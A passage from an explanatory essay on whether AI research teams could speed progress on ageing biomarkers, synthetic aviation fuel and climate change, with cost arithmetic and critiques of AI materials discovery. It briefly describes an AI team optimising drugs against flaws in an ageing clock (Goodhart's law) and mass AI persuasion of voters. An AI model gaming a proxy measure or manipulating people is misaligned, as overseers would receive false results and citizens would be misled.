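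A good biomarker has to do more than predict. Grey hair is a sign of age, but dyeing it doesn't make anyone live longer. Batin and colleagues therefore say that a good biomarker should have a causal link to death, as blood pressure does, and should reverse if ageing reverses. Even a causal measure can mislead. If an ageing clock relies heavily on blood pressure, a pill that lowers blood pressure may reduce a patient's "biological age" by several years. Her risk of a stroke will be lower, but her risk of cancer or dementia may rise with age exactly as before.

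This problem gets worse when an AI research team uses the clock to choose drugs. If the team searches a million combinations for the lowest reading, it will tend to find ones that lower the reading because of flaws in the clock, without affecting aging itself. Amodei asks for biomarkers that are "non-Goodhart-able", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

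To show that a clock works as a surrogate, researchers would need treatments that change both the clock and how long people live. No one has yet proved that any treatment lengthens human life by slowing ageing. Researchers could test clocks in mice, which live only two or three years, but a clock that works in mice may fail in people. Validating the first human clock may therefore require at least one long trial.

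### Turning cells back

The most ambitious approach is cell reprogramming, which makes adult cells behave more like young ones. Biologists can already turn an adult cell back into a stem cell by switching on a few proteins. Doing this throughout a living body would be disastrous, because a heart cell that turned into a stem cell would stop doing its job and might form a tumour. Researchers therefore try to reprogramme cells partially, so that they become younger while remaining the same type of cell.

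*Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* reports that reprogramming has extended the remaining lives of aged animals. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, an essay whose authors include a specialist in cancer cell biology, expresses doubt that this or any other leading proposal will let people live as long as they like. It argues that the body's parts are so interdependent that slowing ageing without serious side effects is extremely hard.

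AI could plausibly help design better reprogramming proteins, since Claude has already designed proteins that attach to chosen targets. But attaching to a target is much simpler than changing a cell's age by the right amount, in every organ, and then stopping. Clocks are an especially poor guide here because reprogramming resets many of the marks on DNA that some clocks measure. Those clocks will show a younger cell whether or not the person will live longer.

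### What researchers expected in 2017

Batin and colleagues described three stages of AI. They expected narrow AI to find combinations of drugs and biomarkers of ageing, and thought this would increase life expectancy the most at a relatively small cost. They expected AGI to bring personal robot doctors, links between brains and computers, and "artificial scientists" that form hypotheses, organise experiments and write papers. They thought superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at everything, would replace ageing bodies with tiny machines or copy minds into computers, reducing the chance of death almost to zero.

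So far, the intellectual work of a scientist appears easier to automate than finding and proving a drug against ageing, the opposite of what the paper assumed. Robin was already proposing hypotheses and analysing experiments before anyone had built an undisputed AGI, while the drug combinations assigned to narrow AI still need long human trials.

The paper was more realistic about delays, warning that medical practice might take decades to adopt narrow AI's laboratory discoveries and that the era of narrow AI could last until 2075. For people who would not live long enough, it suggested freezing their bodies or storing their personal data in the hope that a later AI could reconstruct them. Nobody knows whether either would work. Amodei thinks copying a mind into a computer is almost certainly possible in principle, but he doesn't expect it within 5 to 10 years, even with powerful AI.

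## Synthetic fuels

Synthetic fuels should suit an AI research team better than medicine does, because a chemist can measure within hours how much fuel a new catalyst makes, whereas a trial of a drug against ageing takes years. Chemists have known how to make liquid fuels from simple gases for about a century, but airlines buy very little fuel made with clean electricity because it costs several times as much as ordinary jet fuel. The team's main job would be to make it cheaper.

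Airlines and shipping companies need synthetic fuels most. Jet fuel holds about 12 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy per kilogram and a good battery roughly 0.3, so a long-haul aircraft could not lift the batteries it would need. Ocean-going ships have a similar problem. Batteries also can't supply the methanol and other carbon compounds that some factories use as raw materials.

### Jet fuel from water and carbon dioxide

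Umweltbundesamt (2022), Germany's environment agency, describes the basic process, which has four steps if we count refining separately:

1. An electrolyser uses clean electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen.
2. Other equipment captures carbon dioxide, either from the air or from a concentrated source such as a paper mill's chimney.
3. A catalyst, which speeds up a reaction without being used up, helps the two gases combine. One route, Fischer-Tropsch synthesis, turns the carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide and builds long chains from it. The other makes methanol first.
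4. A refinery converts the result into jet fuel and some by-products.

If CH₂ stands for one link in a chain of fuel, the overall reaction is

CO₂ + 3H₂ → CH₂ + 2H₂O.

Making a litre of jet fuel takes about 0.35 kg of hydrogen and 2.5 kg of carbon dioxide. Two-thirds of the hydrogen turns back into water, and about a sixth of the hydrogen's energy is lost as heat.

In the *KERMIT Study* (2026), the French energy research agency CEA and the engine maker Safran modelled plants that could supply France in 2035. The table shows some of their assumptions, which they call "optimistic yet plausible".

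| Step | Performance | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electrolysis | 66% of the electricity's energy ends up in the hydrogen | €600 per kilowatt |
| Capture from a paper mill | Concentrated carbon dioxide | €2 million per tonne an hour |
| Capture from air | Very dilute carbon dioxide | €11 million per tonne an hour |
| Methanol synthesis | – | €1.7 million per tonne an hour |
| Methanol to kerosene | 56% kerosene, the rest by-products | €3.9 million per tonne an hour |

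Making the hydrogen for one litre of fuel takes 17.4 kWh of electricity at 66% efficiency. Capture, compression and other losses bring the total to between 19 and 24 kWh. The litre of fuel contains about 9.6 kWh, so the whole process is 40% to 50% efficient.

CEA expects the fuel to cost €3,000 to €4,000 a tonne (€2.40 to €3.20 a litre) in 2035, compared with €600 to €1,000 a tonne for fossil kerosene. The EU's aviation safety agency put the average cost for 2025 at €7,520 a tonne, according to SAF Investor's *EASA publishes 2025 reference prices for ReFuelEU Aviation*.

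Production is still tiny. The IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026* reports that the world used more than 100 million tonnes of hydrogen in 2025, of which less than 1 million tonnes came from low-emissions production. According to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade body, plants operating or under construction in June 2026 could make only about 20,000 tonnes of synthetic jet fuel a year, and only one was running. A second, in the US state of Washington, opened on 10 June (Biomass Magazine, *Power-to-liquid SAF plant begins operations in Washington*).

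### What research could make cheaper

No catalyst can get around the conservation of energy. A litre that holds 9.6 kWh needs at least that much energy to make, so better chemistry can at most roughly halve the electricity. This table shows the cost of the electricity alone for one litre:

| Process | Power at 5 cents per kWh | Power at 2 cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| 40% efficient (24 kWh) | $1.20 | $0.48 |
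| 50% efficient (19.2 kWh) | $0.96 | $0.38 |
| Perfect (9.6 kWh) | $0.48 | $0.19 |

Ordinary jet fuel cost $90 a barrel in 2025, or 57 cents a litre. IATA expects an average of $152 a barrel in 2026, or 96 cents a litre, because of war in the Middle East. Even at that price, a litre of fossil fuel costs no more than the electricity needed to make a litre of synthetic fuel, at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. If synthetic fuel had to match the 2025 price, a process that wasted no energy would leave 9 cents a litre for equipment, carbon dioxide and staff. Cutting the price of electricity from 5 cents to 2 cents per kilowatt-hour would save at least as much as eliminating the energy losses.

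The realistic gains from chemistry are smaller. China has set an efficiency standard of about 71% for 2028, according to the IEA, but the standard covers only the stack, the part of an electrolyser that splits the water. If all the energy comes from electricity, electrolysis can't exceed about 85% on this measure. At that limit, even with perfect synthesis, a litre of fuel would take 13.5 kWh of electricity, which costs 68 cents at 5 cents per kWh. Electrolysers that split steam could do better by using waste heat from the synthesis step.

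A better catalyst could also raise the share of kerosene in the product. If that share rose from 56% to 84%, the same plant would make 1.5 times as much jet fuel, though it would have fewer by-products to sell.

Equipment offers more room for improvement. A Chinese electrolyser installed outside China costs $1,500 to $2,400 per kilowatt, several times CEA's assumption, according to IEA figures in Modern Power Systems. If the price is $2,000 and the owner pays it off over 20 years at 8% interest, the annual payment is about $204 per kilowatt. This adds 44 cents to each litre if the electrolyser runs 8,000 hours a year, or 89 cents if it runs only 4,000 hours because it uses solar and wind power. At $600 per kilowatt, the figures would be 13 and 27 cents.

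An AI research team might save more money by designing a standard plant that builders can copy than by finding cheaper electrodes and membranes, because engineering, construction and contingency make up more than half of the installed cost.

New capture materials would matter most for fuel plants that capture carbon dioxide from air. At CEA's prices, with the same loan and 8,000 operating hours a year, the equipment for this adds about €440 to the cost of a tonne of fuel, compared with €80 for equipment that captures it from a paper mill's gases. A material that made air capture equipment as cheap as the paper mill equipment would save €360 a tonne, about a tenth of the projected cost, plus the cost of any energy it saved. CEA thinks paper mills could supply enough carbon dioxide for France's needs in 2035, but perhaps not from 2040, so air capture may become necessary.

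### Power for every aircraft

The world's airlines use 104 billion gallons (about 394 billion litres) of fuel a year. Making all of it synthetically would take 7,560 to 9,450 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity. That is 24% to 30% of the 31,779 TWh the world used in 2025, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). Solar panels produced 2,778 TWh that year and all renewable sources together produced 10,730 TWh, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), so making the fuel would take about three times the world's solar output. Even a perfectly efficient process would need about 3,780 TWh.

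The hydrogen would total about 136 million tonnes a year, more than the world now uses for all purposes. Making it would take about 860 gigawatts (GW) of electrolysers running almost constantly. The world had just over 4 GW at the end of 2025, according to the IEA. Capacity had doubled in a year, and at that rate it would pass 860 GW in about eight years. But new investment decisions fell in 2025, so this growth rate may not last.

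Some people hope that AGI will find new sources of energy. SPE's profile of Hassabis says that it will do so "soon enough" by digesting more physics papers in a second than a person could in a thousand lifetimes. The obvious candidate is fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. Physicists have understood the principle for decades, but nobody sells fusion electricity yet. AI could help to design magnets and control the hot gas, but engineers would still have to build reactors and find out whether the reactor walls survive years of radiation.

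Fusion fuel would cost very little, so the price of power would depend mainly on the cost of the reactor. With the same 20-year loan, a plant that runs 8,000 hours a year would have to cost less than about $1,600 per kilowatt to sell power at 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, even without staff costs. A working reactor that costs ten times as much would not make synthetic fuel cheap. A cheap reactor would provide steady power, so electrolysers could run day and night.

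### What AI has found so far

After a computer predicts that a material should exist, someone still has to make it, test whether it works, and manufacture it in quantity. Reports of AI discoveries often don't distinguish between these stages.

Google DeepMind's GNoME, announced in 2023, mostly concerns the first. Its neural networks estimate the energy of hypothetical crystals, because a crystal with low enough energy should not break down into other compounds. GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystals, of which 380,000 seemed stable. DeepMind called this "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge", according to 404 Media. Researchers who examined a sample said they had "yet to find any strikingly novel compounds".

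According to The Stack, the critics said that many of the predicted compounds have structures chemists already know from other crystals. Even so, a new compound with a familiar structure can still be valuable. The critics also objected to the word "materials", which they would reserve for compounds that do something useful. This objection matters more for fuels, because a stable crystal doesn't necessarily speed up a reaction or absorb carbon dioxide.

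The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tried to automate the next stage, synthesis. Software planned recipes, robots carried them out, and machine-learning tools interpreted the results. The developers reported that the lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days, according to Chemistry World. A published critique concluded that it had discovered no new materials.

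One problem was identifying the compounds. The A-Lab fired X-rays at each powder and compared the resulting pattern with the one the software expected, but a mixture of two known crystals can look like a new one. *Author Correction*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, acknowledges the concerns about both identification and novelty. The January 2026 correction reduced the claim to 36 compounds, as Helix reports. It also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, according to the news aggregator Briefly.

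The A-Lab made 36 compounds in 17 days, about two a day, which is still impressive, but its developers trusted the automated analysis too much. An AI research team that made this mistake thousands of times a day would fill its shared record with false discoveries. Reliable checks matter even more now that the A-Lab has an AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next experiments, as Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports.

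People can work more slowly and be more certain of the result. Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University, describes a team that went through an AI's predictions, removed compounds with rare or toxic elements and chose six to make. The team reported one new crystal, made of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen.

The best recent result for catalysts comes from self-driving laboratories, where software chooses experiments and robots perform them. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) reports that Sargent and colleagues found a record-performing catalyst for making propylene, an ingredient of plastics, in five weeks. They estimated that conventional experiments would have taken 60 weeks. The twelvefold speed-up depends on that estimate. Human experts could also correct the software's reasoning as it learned. The catalyst had passed laboratory tests, unlike most of GNoME's crystals.

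Work on the fuel reactions themselves is at an earlier stage. *Autocata* (2026) describes an AI agent that uses a language model and 79 specialised tools to screen catalysts by computer, including some for turning carbon dioxide into methanol. The candidate catalysts still need more detailed calculations, and nobody has made any of them. The start-up CuspAI wants AI to design the right porous material for any conditions, according to Al Majalla's *AI models are dreaming up the materials of the future*. Such materials might capture carbon dioxide more cheaply, but they are not yet a product.

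### From a good catalyst to a working plant

A catalyst that works well as a few grams of powder may fail in a reactor. Engineers have to shape it into pellets, make it by the tonne, and check that impurities don't poison it. To find out whether it lasts a year, they must run it for a year or find a reliable way to wear it out faster. The next steps are a pilot plant, a larger demonstration plant, finance and construction. Jet fuel made by a new route also needs approval for use in aircraft. The methanol route was still going through approval in 2026.

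Metafuels, a Swiss company that turns methanol into jet fuel, shows how long it can take to bring a synthetic fuel to market. The company started in 2021, and in April 2026 it was still preparing to operate its demonstration plant, according to IO+'s *Swiss SAF pioneer wins €1.92M grant for Rotterdam fuel plant* (2026). It hopes to begin commercial production in Rotterdam in 2030. The Rotterdam plant would first make 12,000 litres a day, and each day's output would supply the world's airlines for about one second.

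Suppose another company spends 60 weeks finding a catalyst and then needs the same nine years. If AI cuts the search to five weeks, the company finishes in just over nine years instead of just over ten. AI could save more time by designing the plant, preparing permit applications and using simulations to find faults before construction starts, but construction would still take months or years.

The first plants are also expensive for their output. At the port of Bilbao, the Spanish company Petronor is building a €146 million plant that will make 2,000 tonnes of fuel a year, according to Ship & Bunker's *Port of Bilbao E-Fuels Plant Set to Start Operations in 2027*. Paying that off over 20 years at 8% interest would add about €7,400 to the cost of each tonne, before electricity. Larger plants should cost less per tonne, but investors have to finance them before anyone knows how well they run.

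Governments therefore carry part of the risk. The EU's public bank lent the German company INERATEC €40 million towards a €108 million project and agreed to share any losses (EIB, *INERATEC POWER-TO-X (IEU GT2)*, 2025). Germany and the state of Brandenburg awarded €350 million to a synthetic aviation fuel plant that should make more than 30,000 tonnes a year from 2030 (Ryan, *Germany Funds Large-Scale eSAF Plant*). Its developers have not yet made their final investment decision and plan to do so by 2027 (Martin, *Concrete Chemicals Advances Hydrogen Production with €350M e-SAF Plant in Schwedt*, 2026).

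European projects under development could make more than 2 million tonnes of synthetic jet fuel a year, while EU and UK rules require about 660,000 tonnes by 2030 (Braakenburg, Muller and colleagues, 2026, *A bottom-up estimate on the costs to produce eSAF in Europe*). But IATA, the airlines' trade body, counted no new final investment decisions in the year to June 2026, and calls the 2030 targets "utterly detached from reality". IATA has an interest in saying this because airlines would rather not pay for the fuel, but its capacity figures support the point.

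Developers need customers who will commit to buying for many years, and some have. The energy company Uniper agreed to take 40,000 tonnes a year for more than ten years from a planned Danish plant (Pollution Online, *Uniper And Arcadia eFuels Sign Long-Term Agreement To Accelerate Aviation Decarbonization*, 2026). Google, McKinsey and others signed binding deals to support a 100,000-tonne plant in Texas (Comoglio, *SABA Members Back Infinium eSAF Facility With Long-Term Deals*, 2026). Most airlines can't afford such deals. Fuel made up about a quarter of their costs in 2025, so paying €3,500 a tonne instead of €800 would raise an airline's total costs by about 85%.

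A trader told S&P Global that other buyers wonder whether to commit now or wait for prices to fall. Confidence in AI could make them more inclined to wait, because buyers who expect an AI research team to halve the cost in five years have good reason not to sign a 15-year contract today. But without contracts, nobody builds the plants where engineers would learn to cut costs.

### Biofuels and batteries

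Most of the alternative jet fuel that airlines buy today comes from waste fats and oils. In Europe it cost €1,925 a tonne in 2025, about a quarter of the estimate for synthetic fuel, but enough raw material is hard to find. Used cooking oil made up roughly 81% of the EU's supply in 2024, according to Fastmarkets' *Europe faces rising SAF demand, slow supply growth after first mandate year*, and the amount available is limited by how much food people fry. Biofuels and synthetic fuels together will meet 0.8% of airlines' needs in 2026. Research could help here too, for example by finding enzymes that turn straw or wood waste into fuel more cheaply. If it succeeded, airlines would need less synthetic fuel, although the supply of material from crops and forests is also limited.

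Running cars directly on electricity is far more efficient than using it to make synthetic fuel for them. If a synthetic-fuel plant is 45% efficient and a car engine turns 30% of the fuel's energy into motion, less than 14% of the original electricity moves the car. With a battery and motor, most of it does. Electric vehicles displaced 1.8 million barrels of oil a day in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’*. That is more than a quarter of the volume that the world's airlines burn.

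Batteries can also power ferries and perhaps short flights. Ships on longer routes could burn methanol directly, which saves the cost of turning it into kerosene. An AI research team trying to replace oil might therefore do more good by improving batteries than jet fuel, at least until only long journeys still relied on oil.

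## Climate change

Switching every airline to clean fuel would cut the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels by less than 3%. Most of the rest comes from power stations, factories, road vehicles and heating. An AI research team could invent cheaper clean technology, run existing equipment more efficiently, or help people decide how to respond and prepare for unavoidable warming.

### Why a perfect invention would take decades to work

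Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends on total emissions since industrialisation began and not on any one year's. Scientists can therefore estimate a remaining carbon budget, the most that people can still emit while keeping warming below a given limit. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers, gave these budgets for the start of 2026:

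| Warming limit | Carbon dioxide left (billion tonnes) | Years left at current emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 170 | 4 |
| 1.7°C | 525 | 12 |
| 2°C | 1,055 | 25 |

Every 177 billion tonnes or so of CO2 adds 0.1°C of warming. According to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), the world will emit 43.3 billion tonnes this year, including 38.2 billion from fossil fuels. At that rate, emissions add 0.1°C about every four years. The remaining budget for 1.5°C is 150 billion tonnes. In September the United Nations said the world would miss that target within years, as Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline* (2026) reports.

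Suppose an AI research team today invents a perfect clean substitute for everything that burns fossil fuel, at no extra cost. The existing equipment lasts 30 years, its ages are evenly spread, and owners replace it only when it wears out. If annual emissions start at E, then after t years they are

E × (1 − t/30).

After ten years, annual emissions are a third lower, but total emissions over the decade are only a sixth lower, because most of the old equipment ran for most of that time. By the time the last old equipment wears out, the world has emitted another 15 × E, or 573 billion tonnes. The table shows how this changes if the invention comes later or owners replace their equipment sooner.

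| Substitute available | Time to replace everything | Further fossil emissions (billion tonnes) | Extra warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 30 years | 573 | 0.32°C |
| Today | 15 years | 287 | 0.16°C |
| In ten years | 30 years | 955 | 0.54°C |
| In ten years | 15 years | 669 | 0.38°C |

Getting the invention ten years sooner avoids about 380 billion tonnes of emissions, and replacing the equipment twice as fast avoids about 290 billion. AI could therefore do nearly as much good by helping people adopt existing technology as by speeding up discovery.

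The example overstates how quickly substitutes could spread, because it assumes that factories can immediately make enough of them and that energy demand stops growing. It understates the speed for cars, which usually last less than 30 years, and for clean fuels that work in existing engines.

A very cheap clean technology could also lead owners to replace equipment early. Suppose a coal plant costs 4 cents per kilowatt-hour to keep running. Clean power at 6 cents may be cheaper than power from a new coal plant, but the owner will still keep the old one running. If clean power falls to 3 cents, closing the plant saves money. This is perhaps the best argument for using AI to make clean technology much cheaper, even where it already competes well with new fossil-fuel equipment.

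### What today's AI might save

The two main estimates of AI's climate benefits concern AI much like today's. The International Energy Agency's *AI and climate change* estimates that wide use of existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. That would be about 5% of energy-related emissions, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025).

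The IEA's examples are fairly mundane. Better routes and driving can make vehicles 5% to 10% more efficient, better control of heating and cooling can save around 10% of a building's energy, and a better fuel mix can make cement production over 2% more efficient. But the agency warns that "there is currently no momentum" to ensure wide adoption, so the effect could be marginal.

Its 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3% of global final energy consumption. It also estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4% that year. This growth could cancel the whole saving, although the IEA expects energy policy and technology to matter much more than it does.

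*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) estimates a much larger saving, of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, from only three sectors. Nicholas Stern, an economist at the London School of Economics, and his colleagues rated how affordable, attractive and accessible each clean option is on a five-step scale. They combined the ratings into a score and used the past growth of similar technologies to turn the score into a market share. They then judged how far AI would improve the ratings, and estimated how it could make renewable power and shared cars more efficient.

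| Sector | What AI does in the estimate | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Gets up to 20% more from solar and wind capacity by managing grids better | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Makes substitutes tastier and, in the high case, as cheap as the originals | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | Encourages shared journeys, finds cheaper batteries and places chargers better | 0.5–0.6 |

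Nearly all the uncertainty is about food. In the high case, substitutes for meat and dairy take 27% to 50% of the market by 2035, instead of 8% to 14%. That would be a very large change in what people eat in less than ten years, and some people will keep buying beef even if a substitute tastes the same and costs no more. Technologies spread along an S-shaped curve, so in the steep middle a slightly more favorable rating can add a lot of market share. Outsiders can't easily test how much this matters, because the data behind the estimates are not public.

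The figure for power also looks optimistic. The IEA estimated that using 1% more renewable energy would save 120 million tonnes by 2035, according to *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*. Stern's figure is 15 times as large, mainly because it relies on the assumption that AI can get far more power out of each wind turbine and solar panel. Good management can reduce the power that grids waste, but it can't make solar panels produce power at night.

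The two totals differ partly because they cover different emissions. The IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes is carbon dioxide from the energy that vehicles, buildings and industry use. Stern and colleagues also include other greenhouse gases, such as methane from cattle, and get most of their reduction from power and food. The estimates overlap mainly in road transport, so neither can be used to check much of the other.

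Neither estimate accounts for AGI. The IEA excludes breakthroughs, and Stern's group considers only current AI, although they assume it can find better proteins and batteries. AGI could do more than either group predicts, but new inventions would have little time to replace old equipment before 2035.

Both savings also fall well short of what is needed. To return warming to 1.5°C by the end of the century, greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but countries' plans would cut them by at most 15%, according to UN figures in dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026). If the world emits about 55 billion tonnes a year, as Stern's figures imply, the gap in 2035 is roughly 16 billion tonnes. The IEA's saving would close about a twelfth of that gap, and Stern's would close between a fifth and a third.

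### What AI has achieved so far

Measured results are much rarer than forecasts. Google DeepMind reported in 2019 that AI could raise the economic value of wind power by 20%. This gain is in money, not in the amount of electricity generated. Better predictions of a wind farm's output let a grid rely less on standby plants, but emissions fall only if those plants burn less fuel.

AI has done well at forecasting. The British Antarctic Survey and the Alan Turing Institute built IceNet, which predicts sea ice from satellite data more accurately than a leading physics-based model, according to Stern and colleagues. Google's FloodHub predicts floods up to five days ahead and sends alerts in more than 80 countries. Warnings can't prevent all of the roughly $50 billion of damage that floods cause each year, because people can move themselves and their animals to higher ground but not their houses.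 The number of countries covered also doesn't show how many people received a warning in time and acted on it.

These forecasts are useful whatever happens to emissions. They can also be used before any power stations are replaced, so adaptation may be where better AI helps soonest. Villagers still need someone they trust to pass on the alert and somewhere safe to go.

AI can also help governments choose policies. One study used machine learning to examine about 1,500 climate policies in 41 countries and identify the ones that cut emissions most. This work suits AI research teams because the records already exist, although it is hard to separate a policy's effect from other changes that happened at the same time.

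AI can find methane leaks from oil and gas fields in satellite images. This could quickly cut emissions of a strong greenhouse gas, because crews can often repair a leak without replacing the whole plant. But operators with no reason to fix leaks may ignore them, however quickly AI finds them.

### The electricity AI uses

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's total, and the IEA expects this to reach 950 TWh in 2030. Demand from data centres built for AI rose by 50% in 2025. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. But an AI research team would consist of agents, and agents and reasoning models can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text answers.

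The resulting emissions are fairly small. The IEA put them at about 180 million tonnes in its 2025 report and expects about 350 million in 2035, or 2% of emissions from electricity. With rapid adoption they could reach 500 million, according to RiEnergia. These figures leave out emissions from making chips and from the steel and cement in the buildings, according to e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels*.

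The IEA estimates that AI could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes, four times what it expects data centres to emit in 2035. But the savings are much less certain than the data centres' emissions, because millions of companies and households would have to adopt AI for this purpose, whereas the data centres are already running.

A research team's own share would be tiny. The 200,000 chips in the earlier worked example could support 15 million human equivalents. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, then:

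- 200,000 × 1.5 kilowatts = 300 megawatts
- 300 megawatts × 8,760 hours = 2.6 TWh a year
- 2.6 TWh × 0.43 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour = 1.1 million tonnes a year

The 0.43 kg is roughly the average for data centres in 2024, based on IEA figures. The team would offset its emissions if it cut the world's fossil emissions by one part in 30,000. This is a strong reason to use AI in climate research, but it doesn't justify the other data centres, most of which are used for unrelated work such as answering customers' questions or making videos.

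The effect also depends on how the companies get their power. Technology companies signed about 40% of corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to Enlit, and their money may help new kinds of nuclear and geothermal plant reach the market. But developers may install 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas power at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, and those plants could still be running 30 years after they are built.

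### Should the world count on AI to find the answer?

Some technology leaders expect AI to make up for its energy use by finding new solutions. In a 2024 essay, for example, Amodei wrote that he expected AI to improve carbon removal, clean energy and laboratory-grown meat. In *Green and intelligent*, a guest post on Google's website, Stern (2024) wrote that AI and machine learning could "give us a chance to stay within 1.5℃".

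Critics reply that people already know most of the solutions, and that cost, permits, politics and vested interests hold them back. An illuminem summary of an MIT Technology Review article warns that AI's climate promise could remain an "overhyped offset". A carbon offset lets a polluter keep polluting by paying for an emissions cut elsewhere, and in AI's case the cut depends on an invention that nobody has made yet.

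The critics have good evidence that existing technology works. Clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2025, according to *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). *Émissions de CO₂* (We Demain, 2026) reports that 40 countries significantly cut their fossil emissions while their economies grew between 2016 and 2025, up from 22 in the previous decade.

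But solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are not yet spreading fast enough to offset all the extra emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause. Their growth offset about two-thirds of those emissions in 2026, and the share will be only 64% to 79% by 2028 even if countries build these technologies faster. Fossil emissions will probably fall by 0.4% in 2026, but Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes this largely to the war in Iran and gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Pierre Friedlingstein, who led the research, says a rebound in 2027 is possible.

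Many delays have little to do with missing ideas. A new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in rich countries, and waiting times for transformers and cables have doubled in three years, according to the IEA. Some solutions need almost no technology. If British households turned their thermostats down by one degree, they would save £670 million and 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

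But the critics are wrong to treat cost as separate from invention. Solar power spread largely because engineers and factories made panels cheap, and AI might make batteries or clean steel cheaper too. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. The IEA has since lowered this to about 35%. The basic ideas behind these technologies already exist, but better engineering can determine whether anyone buys them.

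The critics are therefore mostly right about the next ten years, and about electricity and cars, where good substitutes are already on sale. After those ten years, the optimists have a better case for steel, cement and long flights.

Neither side's case supports waiting. In the table above, replacing equipment over 30 years, starting today, leads to 573 billion tonnes of further emissions. Waiting ten years for an AI invention so good that everyone switches within 15 years of its arrival leads to 669 billion. The comparison assumes today's technology could replace everything, which it can't, but it can already replace coal plants and most cars.

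Governments could both build clean power now and pay for AI research. The two conflict only when they need the same scarce resources. Data centres already compete with factories, heat pumps and electric cars for power and grid connections, and the IEA warns that their growth could come at the expense of electrification.

### Plans and persuasion

AI could shorten some of the delays that critics describe. It could compare thousands of routes for a power line, prepare permit applications and predict which connections would overload the grid. If half of an eight-year project is planning and AI makes that half instant, the line still takes four years to build. Opponents could also use AI to write longer and better objections, and officials might take longer to decide as a result. Speeding up permits probably requires new rules or more staff as well as faster paperwork.

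Companies that sell coal, oil or gas lose money when customers switch to an alternative, however good it is. An AI could work out which workers and towns a policy would hurt and how much it would cost to compensate them. This might make a deal possible, but legislators would still have to approve the money, and some opponents would rather keep their influence than take the payment.

AI might also change what people want. Stern and colleagues cite research finding that changes in behaviour could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 40% to 70% by 2050. Their estimate for food relies partly on AI nudging people towards meat substitutes. Google Maps already suggests routes that use less fuel. Few people would object, because they asked for directions and can easily choose another route.

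If a million copies of a persuasive model each studied one voter and said whatever was most likely to win support for a carbon tax, even people who want the tax should worry, since an oil company could run the same campaign against it and may be able to afford more copies. A reasonable test of such persuasion is whether people would still agree after learning who paid for the message and hearing the best reply to it. By this standard, it would be fine for AI to answer honest questions about a local wind farm but not to exploit people's fears.

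The World Economic Forum's *What is AI's role in the climate transition* (2025) says that market forces alone are unlikely to put AI to work on the climate, and it calls on governments to play an active part. Companies can make money by using AI to find more oil as well as to save fuel. Stern's estimate leaves out any effect on polluting industries.

### Removing carbon and reflecting sunlight

People could take carbon dioxide out of the air after emitting it. New methods, which exclude planting trees, remove about 2.2 million tonnes a year. That offsets less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions, according to the Global Carbon Project. Reversing 0.1°C of warming would mean removing about 177 billion tonnes, which would take some 80,000 years at the current rate. At $100 a tonne, it would cost nearly $18 trillion.

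An AI research team might make carbon removal much cheaper by finding better materials, but someone would still have to pay for a product that benefits everyone and earns little from any one customer. People who live above a storage site, or who farm land that a government wants for forests, should also have a say. Companies might use the promise of later removal, or of AI, to excuse emissions now.

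Reflecting sunlight could cool the planet much sooner. Aircraft would spread fine particles high in the atmosphere to reflect a little sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions have this effect naturally, and Mount Pinatubo's in 1991 cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two. But the particles would not reduce the carbon dioxide that makes the oceans more acidic, and they could change where rain falls.

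AI could simulate many ways of doing this and help predict which regions would get less rain, but it could not decide how much risk one country may impose on another. A single rich country could probably afford to start alone, and no international body has clear authority to choose the world's temperature. The particles fall out of the air within a few years, so people would have to keep replacing them for as long as the extra carbon dioxide remained in the air. If people stopped suddenly, most of the warming that the particles had been offsetting would return within a decade or two, leaving people and wildlife little time to adapt.

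## Whether the benefits justify the risks, and whether they need AGI

The hopeful forecasts for medicine, fuels and climate all depend on an AI research team working on the problem people give it. Amodei's promise to investors came with the condition "if we do this right", and in *The Adolescence of Technology* he calls the odds good "if we act decisively and carefully". If people don't, the worst outcome he considers is the extermination of humanity. Whether to build AGI therefore depends on the size of the benefits, how likely the worst outcome is, whether waiting would make it less likely, and whether safer AI could deliver most of the same benefits.

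### Would the team do what people ask?

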